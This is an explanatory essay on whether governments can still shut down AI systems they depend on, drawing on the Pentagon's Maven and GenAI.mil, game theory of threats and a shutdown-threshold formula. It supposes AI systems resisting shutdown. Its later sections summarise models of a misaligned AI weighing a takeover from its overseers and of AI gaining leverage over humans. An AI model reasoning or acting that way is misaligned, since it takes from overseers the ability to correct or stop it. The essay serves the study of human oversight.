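# Can a government still shut down an AI system that its defense or administration depends on?

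## What does it mean to shut down an AI system that a state depends on?

Shutting down an AI system means ending its operation, for one function or for all of them. It is the last resort of the system's overseers, the people and bodies with the right to restrict, replace or switch it off. If testing has missed a fault and monitoring has caught it late, they can still switch the system off. Researchers who study how to control AI models that nobody fully trusts mostly assume that overseers can stop a system they catch misbehaving. That assumption is safe enough for a chatbot on trial in one office, but less so for software that an army uses to find its targets or that most of a defense ministry's staff open every week, because stopping the software also stops some of the work. An institution's dependence on a system is the loss it would suffer if the system stopped and the institution turned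 to the best available substitute.

### What a model is, and why its overseers may not trust it

Most of the systems at issue run on large language models. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and software that uses them to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a paragraph, computer code or a plan. During training, a computer adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts its training text well. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, contrasts language models with computer-vision models. Developers often tune a vision model on specialized images for one job, such as spotting vehicles, whereas a language model is trained on web text, books and code, which makes it useful for many jobs. This is one reason the same model can be used in so many offices.

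A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its overseers did not intend. It is untrusted if its overseers cannot rule out that it is misaligned, so an untrusted model may be harmless. Engineers can look at every weight in a model, but according to *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on what makes AI systems hard to switch off, they do not understand trained networks well enough to tell whether a model has goals at all, let alone which. Testing does not settle the matter either, since a model that has behaved well in every test could still behave differently in an untested situation. Overseers considering a shutdown will therefore often be able to estimate roughly what they would lose by it, but not how dangerous it would be to leave the model running.

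### How a model reaches a government user

Soldiers and officials seldom use a model directly. A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains it. A cloud company runs it on servers that the government has cleared for its data. A software company connects it to the agency's records and tools, and the agency allows the resulting system onto one of its networks and controls who may log in. One firm can have two of these roles, as Google does when it supplies its Gemini models through its own cloud.

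The Maven Smart System, a US military platform for intelligence and targeting data, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analytics company, has been the main contractor since. Before Maven, analysts might check separate systems for drone video, radar and signals intelligence, sometimes working from printouts. Maven puts these sources on one map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. A user picks a target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result.

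Maven seems to save a great deal of labor. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, according to CSIS, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq War targeting cell that had more than 2,000. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine command gained access in October 2026, and that defense officials say they used the system to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war in Iran. The Pentagon's count measures speed, not whether the targets were the right ones.

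Maven used computer vision before it used language models. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects language models to Maven's data and users. On classified networks the model was Claude, because its developer, Anthropic, was the first of the leading AI companies to deploy there. An analyst's question passed through Maven and Palantir's platform before it reached Claude, all inside a closed military network.

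Sources differ on who owns Maven. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* relays a Marine Corps message that describes the platform as government-owned and contractor-operated. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Both accounts may be right about different parts of the system, since the Marine Corps message also describes the software as commercial and the data and interfaces as the department's, and the services pay for licenses. Ownership matters for shutdown because a government that licenses a system can lose access to it even if it wants to keep using it.

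GenAI.mil, a portal for more routine work, gives the Pentagon's more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chat models. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, dates the portal to December 2025, when Gemini went live on it. Versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, were added on August 31, 2026. All of them run at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security grade for sensitive but unclassified data. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) says the work is planning, policy, logistics and administration, and that officials do not intend to use the models for combat. The Navy Department ordered its organizations to move to GenAI.mil by the end of April. The Pentagon told Congress that nine writers had used the portal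 to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

User counts are a poor measure of dependence. A senior official said the portal had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), and by July it supported more than 100,000 custom agents, which are assistants set up for particular tasks (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). But BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* found that in the portal's first months, some service members valued it for memos, slides and award packages, while others doubted that it could do much more. Someone who has it draft a memo once a week would lose an hour or so if it were shut down, while twenty people using an AI system to do the targeting work of 2,000 would lose most of their output without it.

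### Four acts under one name

"Shutdown" can mean at least four different things, and they differ a good deal in what they cost and what they achieve.

Overseers can suspend one function of a system and leave the rest running. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists six baseline capabilities for Maven: battlespace management, target management, AI-enabled planning, computer-vision detections, machine-assisted disclosure (help with deciding what intelligence to share with allies) and generative AI. In principle, the Pentagon could switch off generative AI and keep the map, the data feeds and the computer-vision detections, but the functions overlap. The disclosure tool, for example, contains a policy library that runs on a language model. Overseers may want to suspend a function after an accident as well as out of distrust. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children killed in a US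 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, disputes that account and thinks human error is likely.

The effects of suspending a small function are fairly easy to picture. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent that cut one cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Without the agent, the unit would need 85 more hours for that workflow, and people who still know how to do it. The Army also has a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about waivers and procedures. Without it, recruiters would again take those questions to senior recruiters.

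Revocation means withdrawing a model's access to a network, a body of data or a task, though the model itself may continue to exist. Maven has separate accounts for unclassified, secret and top secret networks, and until October 2026 the Marine Corps could use it only on the secret one. The Pentagon could similarly bar a model from top secret data but keep using it for routine paperwork. This would limit what a misaligned model could learn or damage inside the government, but it would not affect the model's work for other customers.

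Replacement means swapping in another model with the aim of keeping the same functions running. The Pentagon did this in 2026 when it ordered Claude out of its systems after a contract dispute. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) quotes Sankar's claim that the change had no operational impact. Toh and Mullins have reason to treat that claim with caution, given reports that the military struggled to unwind Claude from critical systems. How hard a swap is depends on the network. GenAI.mil already offers its users several models side by side, whereas adding a model to a classified network takes a good deal of integration work. A swap can address a worry about one model or one supplier, but it doesn't help if overseers distrust every available model for the same reason. It also leaves the institution as dependent as before on having some model.

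Ending all copies is the most drastic of the four acts. A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone who holds the file can copy it exactly. If the developer has kept the weights private, a government has to reach the developer, the cloud companies and any closed network with its own copy. Who has the legal authority to order all of that is a separate question. If the developer has published the weights, removing every copy is nearly impossible. Clubic reports that the Pentagon now relies partly on such open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron, and that Sankar recommends keeping control of the weights where necessary. His advice makes sense for a customer who fears that a vendor will withdraw a model, but no government can recall a model whose weights have been published.

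### Ability and willingness

*Can't we just unplug it?* responds to officials at Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office who asked whether they could unplug an AI that became too dangerous. It describes six properties that can make this difficult. A system may gain power too fast for anyone to react, or too quietly for anyone to notice. It may have so many backups that no single cut stops it, which the essay calls robustness. It may also defend itself or spread. Finally, people may depend on it so much that they would lose too much by stopping it.

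Robustness limits overseers' ability to shut down a system, while dependence can make them unwilling to do so even when they are fully able. Suppose a defense minister had a single command that stopped every copy of a model at once and that the model could not block. She might still not use it in the middle of a war because her targeting staff could not work without the model. Whether a government can still shut down a system it depends on is mainly a question of willingness.

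The essay compares an AI system that others depend on to a bank that is too big to fail, and gives two reasons why dependence protects the system. First, removing it would damage other things of value, which makes removal less attractive to everyone. Second, the particular people who value those things have a reason to resist. People may therefore not agree to shut the system down, even when the danger is fairly clear. The essay predicts that the most immediate obstacles will come from this collateral damage rather than from machines that fight back. This prediction is a guess, but it requires no assumption about the system's goals.

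### Two early warnings

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried mostly about whether people would be able to turn a machine off in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it, since machines work faster than their operators can think. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes are good, and the operators of a machine likewise "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In an early statement of the misalignment problem, he concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

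Wiener's military example is still apt. He argued that a machine that learns to fight from war games may win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival if the rules of the game do not match what the country wants. He also compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave in a Roman household, who must often have dominated his master. The second comparison is closer to dependence, but Wiener did not develop it.

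Forty years later, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in *Wired* magazine, quoted a passage that gives the argument from dependence in full. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which reveals only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

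Kaczynski's passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people. People let them make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make well. People could still switch the machines off, but "turning them off would amount to suicide". This happens without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it, and no step requires malice from a machine or stupidity from a person. When Joy took his worries about Kurzweil's future to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis, who was talking about humans merging with robots, replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That reply would be no comfort as an answer to Kaczynski's passage, in which people become dependent on the machines by getting used to them.

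The passage is weak evidence because it is a thought experiment, which starts with machines that outdo people at everything and ends with a society that cannot survive without them. No armed force depends that heavily on Maven, which did not exist ten years ago. But a government may leave a suspect system running even when shutting it down would not be suicide, if it thinks losing the system would be worse than the harm it suspects. For a targeting cell that now has 20 members, the loss depends on whether the army could still find the 1,980 other people it would need without the system, and on how long it would take to train them.

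## When is a threat to switch it off believable?

Overseers can benefit from an off switch without pressing it. They can threaten to shut a system down unless its vendor, the company that supplies the model, lets auditors in, or unless the model stops working around its access limits. If the threat works, the government gets what it wanted and keeps the system. But a threat works only if its target believes it, and a vendor has little reason to believe one from an army whose 20 targeting staff cannot do their work without the vendor's software.

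### Threats that would hurt the threatener

The standard account of such threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960. Schelling (1980) points out that some people threaten only what they would want to do anyway, as when a firm warns that it will cut its price if a competitor does. By contrast, a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour would rather not strike, even after the employer refuses. Its threat is useless unless it can show that it "would, ex post, have an incentive to carry it out". A government that threatens to shut down a system it depends on is in the union's position whenever the shutdown would do it more harm than good.

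A few threats are believable without such a demonstration. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* recalls that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had spent the night calculating whether they should. Other threats, Schelling writes, are "bound to look like bluffs". People would believe a defense ministry that threatened to switch off a model for directing fire onto the ministry's own troops, but they would be less likely to believe the same threat over a late audit report.

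Whether a ministry's threat to switch off an AI system is believable depends on whether the ministry would be better off carrying it out once the vendor has refused. Comparing the two sides' losses does not settle much, even if the vendor would lose a contract worth billions and the ministry some weeks of work. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sets out to disprove the idea that a threat is believable if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling had already rejected that idea, noting that a driver can threaten to smash another driver's old car with his own new one, and that the threat may work if the other driver believes it.

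### Solving the game from its last move

Reinhard Selten, a German economist, turned this idea into a formal test. According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), Selten noted in 1964 that Schelling had raised questions about how people commit themselves to threats, and that the game theory of the day had assumed those questions away. Selten introduced subgame perfection a year later, according to Econlib. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution of a game, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Subgame perfection excludes these by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point of the game onward, including points the players would never reach by following them.

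In the shutdown game, the overseers first announce that they will shut the system down if the vendor refuses an audit. The vendor then accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the overseers either shut the system down or leave it running.

The game can be solved by starting with the overseers' last decision, which is whether to carry out the threat. In an example with invented numbers, the overseers would lose 164 units from a shutdown and avert an expected harm of 50. Shutting the system down would leave them 114 worse off, so they would leave it running. The vendor can work this out, so it refuses the audit. If the overseers would lose only 23 units, a shutdown would leave them 27 better off. A vendor that prefers an audit to losing the contract would then accept the audit, and no shutdown would take place.

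When shutting the system down would leave the overseers worse off than tolerating a refusal, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the vendor accepts because the overseers plan a shutdown after any refusal. The vendor never refuses, so the overseers never have to carry out their plan. This equilibrium fails Selten's test because the overseers would not shut the system down if the vendor did refuse.

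An unexplained refusal can also raise the overseers' estimate of the chance of a serious problem, for example from 5 percent to 20 percent. If the possible harm is 1,000 units, the expected harm rises from 50 to 200, and a shutdown that does 164 units of harm becomes worthwhile. The same threat can therefore be believable when the breach is grave but not when it is minor.

This gives anyone who wants to evade the threat a reason to go in small steps. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, discusses this tactic, usually called salami slicing. The paper examines a proposal that the United States and China deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. It lists seven conditions for deterrence, most of which also apply here. The unwanted act must cross a line that the threatener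 can monitor and has clearly announced. The threatener must be believably able and willing to respond. The response must harm the target more than the act would benefit it, and the target must respond to incentives. A government with full control over its own networks easily meets the condition about ability, but its dependence on the AI system mainly makes its willingness to respond less believable.

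Schelling adds that some threats need a matching promise. To make spies give themselves up, the police have to promise immunity as well as threaten relentless pursuit, because otherwise a spy who comes forward is no better off. Likewise, a vendor that expects to be replaced by the ministry next year whatever it does has no reason to open its records now.

### How likely must the danger be?

The last move is a choice between two losses, which a short formula can compare. Let v be the value the system adds per day. Let q be the share of that value that a fallback can supply, meaning the people, procedures, software or other model able to take over the work. Let T be the number of days until a full replacement is running. The loss is then (1 − q)v for each day without the system, and (1 − q)vT over the whole gap. Switching also has a one-off cost, c, for jobs such as moving data and retraining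 staff.

Against this stands the harm H that a shutdown would avert if the system really is dangerous, multiplied by the probability p that it is. Shutdown pays when

pH > (1 − q)vT + c.

Dividing by H gives the probability of danger above which overseers should act:

p* = [(1 − q)vT + c] / H.

The following numbers are invented and only show how the formula behaves. One unit is the value the system adds in a day, so v = 1. Suppose switching loses 20 units of value and the possible harm is 1,000 units, nearly three years of the system's work.

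| Fallback share (q) | Days to replacement (T) | Cost of shutdown | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 180 | 164 | 0.164 |
| 0.7 | 180 | 74 | 0.074 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 28 | 0.028 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 23 | 0.023 |

If the fallback is weak and a replacement takes six months, overseers should switch the system off only if they think the chance of danger is above about one in six. If the fallback is good and a replacement takes ten days, a chance of one in 40 is enough to justify switching off the same system over the same danger. In this example, the speed of replacement matters more than the quality of the fallback. Once replacement takes only ten days, most of the remaining loss is the one-time loss from switching.

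If the possible harm were only 150 units, a shutdown in the first row would do more damage than it could prevent. Overseers would then do better to leave the system running even if they were certain of the danger.

The overseers also have to accept some false alarms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses when a government should press an off switch and warns that false alarms could be harmful. By the formula, they should also be common. If overseers act when the probability of disaster is exactly one in six, about five shutdowns in six will be unnecessary. If they act at a probability of 0.023, they will order more than 40 unnecessary shutdowns for each one that averts a disaster. Each of those shutdowns would still have been the right decision given what the overseers knew, though a minister might find it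 hard to defend repeated false alarms to parliament. A good fallback also helps here, by reducing the loss from each false alarm from 164 units to 23.

Overseers can work out separately for each function how much suspicion would justify suspending it. Senior recruiters are the obvious fallback for the Army's recruiting chatbot, so a slight suspicion would be enough to suspend it. The same suspicion might not justify suspending the targeting software, even if both ran on the same model.

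### When being off is costly

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action but is not certain how much the action is worth to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The off state is worth zero, so a rational human allows every action worth zero or more and stops the rest.

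The robot's only goal in this game is to benefit the human. Suppose it assigns a 60 percent chance to the action being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 6, because the human will stop the action if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

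"The Off-Switch Game" sets the value of the off state at zero "without loss of generality". This is mathematically correct, because adding the same amount to every outcome changes nobody's choice, but it affects what the overseer's permission means. If zero is instead an ordinary day on which the system runs and does nothing objectionable, being off is worth −d, where d is the damage a shutdown does. A rational overseer then allows every action worth more than −d, including harmful ones. If d is 164, as in the first row of the table, the overseer will allow an action that does 150 units of damage, whereas if d is 23, the overseer will stop any action that does more than 23.

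An action that causes harm H with probability p is worth −pH on average, so the human switches the robot off when pH exceeds d, which is the same inequality as before. An official who leaves a suspect system running may therefore have judged it harmless, or may have judged it only less harmful than being without it. An outsider cannot tell which from the decision alone.

The robot also has less reason to ask. In the example with 10 and −10, a human who would lose 23 from a shutdown would never press the switch, so waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Even a perfectly well-meaning system therefore gains nothing from human oversight if a shutdown would hurt the humans more than any action they might want to stop. The loss d is high in this game because the off switch stops all of the system's work. One solution is to let the human refuse a single action while the rest of the work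 continues.

The result about waiting also depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Their calculations for imperfect humans assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human's mistakes follow a particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculations to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that five statistics determine what the robot does. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also find that a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. They also consider humans who cannot rank some outcomes against each other. This is realistic for a ministry weighing civilian deaths against delayed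 intelligence reports, because using the threshold formula means measuring both in the same unit.

All of this work assumes that the robot shares the human's aims. Overseers of an untrusted model cannot assume that, so they cannot use the theorem to predict whether their system would interfere with the switch. The analysis of the human's side still applies.

### When waiting makes sense

Overseers who suspect a system but fear being without it will often want to wait before shutting it down. Whether they should wait depends on how much more or less disruption a later shutdown would cause.

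Suppose again that a shutdown today would cause a loss of 164 units, and that a program to build a fallback will reduce this to 23 in three months. Waiting avoids 141 units of loss but risks the 1,000-unit harm during those months, so it is the better choice if the probability of that harm is below about 14 percent.

Now suppose no one builds a fallback and offices keep moving work onto the system. After three months it adds 1.5 units of value a day, the fallback covers only 10 percent, and replacement would take 240 days. A shutdown would now mean losing 344 units, and the threshold for shutting the system down has risen from 0.164 to 0.344. A government that put the chance of danger at 20 percent should have shut the system down at the start, but after three months its best choice is to keep it running, even though the evidence has not changed.

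Even so, the overseers have one good reason to wait, because tests may show whether the system is dangerous. If three months of testing would show this for certain, and the chance of danger is 20 percent, they would face the loss of 344 units only one time in five, or about 69 units on average. They should then wait as long as the risk in the meantime stays below roughly 9 percent. But this holds only if the tests are conclusive, and tests for hidden aims are not yet conclusive.

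An official might see all this and still end up with a system that nobody can switch off. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows how with an example about floods. A government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it would prefer to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the levees. If the government could convince everyone that it would never build levees, no one would build there and it would not need any.

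Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan at the start is no longer best once people have acted on their expectations of it. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, what people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second. A government that waits until the second period to pick the best policy takes people's earlier behavior as given, so it ignores how its expected choice affected that behavior. The problem can arise even when officials think carefully about the whole future, because nothing makes later officials consider how expectations of their choices affected what people did earlier.

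Government offices are in the same position as the house builders. An office that expects the system to stay can let its old software lapse and stop training people to do the work by hand. When many offices do this, q falls and T rises. A shutdown is then no longer worthwhile for the overseers, so the system stays, as the offices expected.

The opposite guess can also come true. Suppose everyone thinks the chance of danger is 10 percent. If offices expect a shutdown, they keep their fallbacks, the threshold stays near 0.023, and the overseers would shut the system down. If offices expect no shutdown, they drop their fallbacks, the threshold rises to 0.164, and the overseers would leave the system on. One office that keeps its paper forms while the others scrap theirs changes very little. Myerson describes many social problems of this kind, in which people are stuck in the worse of two equilibria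 because each correctly predicts what the others will do. He argues that they can leave it only if someone they accept as a leader changes everyone's expectations at once. A defense minister could do that, but a speech will not be enough if the offices think she will change her mind when the time comes.

### Making it costly to back down

Kydland and Prescott's remedy is to bind the government to rules in advance. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a rule may prescribe the same course in all circumstances, such as never providing flood relief, or different responses to different circumstances. A shutdown rule would be the second kind. It needs a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that starts either a shutdown or a formal decision on whether to shut the system down.

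Schelling lists several ways to bind oneself. The threatener can remove the option of backing down, like a driver who goes too fast to stop. It can hand the decision to someone else who has a motive to carry out the threat. Or it can attach a penalty to backing down, for instance by staking its reputation in public. A penalty works only if it exceeds the net loss from carrying out the threat. If a shutdown would cause a loss of 164 and avert an expected loss of 50, overseers will go through with it only if the penalty for backing down is more than 114. If the penalty is smaller, they will back down and incur it, which adds to their losses.

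A sufficient penalty also means that if the vendor refuses anyway, the overseers have to carry out a shutdown that leaves the country 114 units worse off. Schelling notes that both sides then want to undo the commitment. He advises leaving as little room for judgment as possible, because both sides will use any room they have to avoid the painful outcome. The trigger should be a visible act, even one that does little harm in itself. An unapproved network connection is a better trigger than "bad faith" because overseers can see it and cannot easily argue it away.

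He also recommends dividing a large threat into small ones. A donor who threatens to end all foreign aid may not convince anyone, but one who cuts aid a little for each misuse of funds can show that the threat is serious. For an AI system, this would mean withdrawing one function or one data source after each breach. Each step would do little harm to the government, so the overseers would take it, and taking it would make the next threat more believable. This also works well against salami slicing, because even a small breach has consequences.

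### Where the calculation is weakest

The formula needs a value for p, and nobody knows how to measure it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives several reasons why tests before deployment are a poor guide: they cover narrow tasks, the model may have seen the questions in training, and real users give it tools and permissions that the testers did not. A test may also show that a model can do something dangerous without showing how likely it is to do it. These gaps leave overseers uncertain, but they are not evidence of a hidden danger.

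Honest experts may therefore put p anywhere between, say, 0.01 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.164 is in the middle of that range, so the decision depends on which experts the minister believes, and people who need the system have a reason to prefer the low estimates. The most useful effect of a good fallback may be that it lowers the threshold to 0.023, near the bottom of the range, so that most of the experts would agree on what to do even though they disagree about the risk.

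The formula works badly for harms that cannot be undone. If H is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold in the first row drops to about one in 600. Almost any suspicion would then justify a shutdown, and a government that followed the rule could hardly use AI for anything important. Losing the system in a war might be irreversible too, which would raise v. But the formula leaves out that overseers who keep a copy of the weights can restart a system they stopped by mistake, while they cannot reverse a catastrophe. This is a reason to shut the system down somewhat earlier than the threshold suggests.

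*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that if overseers wait until a system has proved dangerously capable, it may already be able to prevent its own shutdown. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to reach a related conclusion. In his model, humans facing an AI that does not care about them stay as well off as before only while the AI needs what they supply or they can inflict losses on it that are large compared with what it can produce. He assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. A party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms, so the weakening party may prefer to act while it still can. The model concerns humanity and AI as a whole rather than one ministry and one contract, and its conclusion depends on the assumption about leverage. But it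 does identify a disadvantage of waiting that the threshold leaves out.

A believable threat could backfire if the system pursues its own aims. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a misaligned system that earns a reward r in every period it runs, values each future period at 99 percent of the one before, and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown in each. Its expected reward is about 50r if it cooperates. If it takes control from its overseers, it earns 99r minus whatever reward it loses in the takeover, so it does better by taking control if that loss is less than about 49r.

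Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and his result depends heavily on this assumption. If a failed attempt ended in shutdown, the system would need better than even odds of success to gain from trying, even if the attempt had no other drawback. That rules out takeovers by weak systems but not by strong ones. His formulas also imply that the system gains nothing from a takeover if the chance of shutdown is zero. A misaligned system that its overseers depend on too much to ever switch off therefore has no reason to fight them, so they could learn little about its aims from its good behavior.

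Finally, many systems cannot respond to threats at all. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behavior, and that a powerful AI outside human control may not fit this description. A vision model that marks trucks in drone video doesn't fit it either, because it cannot perceive such a threat. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down. Threatening to shut down such a system if it misbehaved would give it a reason to misbehave.

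The vendor can usually understand a threat to switch off its system, and it has revenue to lose. It can respond by handing over records, fixing known faults and accepting limits on access, but it cannot promise that its model has no hidden aims. Overseers cannot rely on deterrence against that danger, so they have to decide whether to shut the system down by comparing the harm they expect from it with the disruption from losing it. A government that keeps this disruption small can stop a dangerous system even if neither the system nor its vendor believed that it would.

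## How do armed forces and government offices come to need the system?

Switching off a new tool causes little loss in its first weeks, because its users still remember how they worked without it. The loss grows later, mostly through decisions that people make for other reasons. In the formula for the cost of a shutdown, (1 − q)vT + c, such a decision can raise the system's daily value v, the time to full replacement T or the one-off switching cost c, or it can lower q, the share of the work that a fallback can do. The best-documented case is the Pentagon's use of Claude inside Maven, although much of the public record comes from unnamed officials and people with commercial interests.

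### Prompts, permits and data

Users first come to depend on a model through the prompts and workflows they build around it. A prompt is the written instruction that tells a model what to do, and a workflow is a series of automated tasks. People get both right by trial and error, and wording that suits one model may work badly with another. In March 2026, Air Force Times (2026) carried a Reuters report that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to one of Reuters' sources, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to replace Claude. Such rebuilding raises c. In the earlier example with a weak fallback and a six-month gap, doubling c from 20 to 40 units raises the cost of a shutdown only from 164 to 184. If a replacement takes ten days, the same change raises the cost from 28 to 48, so prompts matter most where the model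 is otherwise easy to replace.

A model also needs security approval for each network it runs on, and a rival without that approval cannot replace it, however good the rival is, which raises T. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok still worked only on the Pentagon's unclassified networks in mid-February 2026, and an official conceded that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, a gap of that length raises the cost from 164 units to between 312 and 458. His estimate was probably too high for Maven, because the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that all of Maven's work had moved "months ago"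 (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

Governments can undo this step fairly easily by approving several models in advance. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight in May. The Pentagon's strategy also calls for adopting new models within 30 days of their release. If a replacement took 30 days, the cost in the example would fall to 44 units. But Kane and Chaudhry note that the department has not expanded its capacity to evaluate models to match. Overseers who replace a distrusted model that quickly may have barely tested the new one.

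Data ties an institution to the platform more than to the model. In 2024, Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS, and industry sources say the number has risen considerably since. If the Pentagon switched off Maven and not just the language model, engineers would have to connect every source to something else, which would raise both c and T. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Retiring those systems also lowers q.

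Toh and Mullins call data "the new dependency" and argue that the military has little control over its data pipelines, which it mostly rents. NATO allies also use Maven, so shutting it down could interrupt their work as well as the Pentagon's, though how much the allies would lose is not public.

More users also raise v. A senior official put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management system. Offices that see this growth and funding have good reason to expect Maven to stay.

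### Posts and skills

A fallback needs staff, and an AI system that saves labor makes them harder to justify. Michael says AI can cut the drafting of a report to Congress from 200 hours of staff time to five (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020. Those would occupy about 140 full-time staff at 200 hours each, but only three or four at five hours each. Another official asked a short-staffed team to write its report with GenAI.mil, and the team called the result its best in five years. A team that can do this has a weaker case for filling its vacancies, and each post that stays empty lowers q. There seem to be no public figures for how many posts the Pentagon has cut or left empty because of AI.

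People who stay may also get worse at the work. The best-known measurement comes from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centers had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the software was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, so they had learned to find adenomas long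 before they had the software.

The result could still have another cause, because the researchers compared two periods and did not control for everything that changed between them. More of the later patients were men, but that should have raised the detection rate, since doctors find more adenomas in men. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking for adenomas, which could greatly affect how many they found. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

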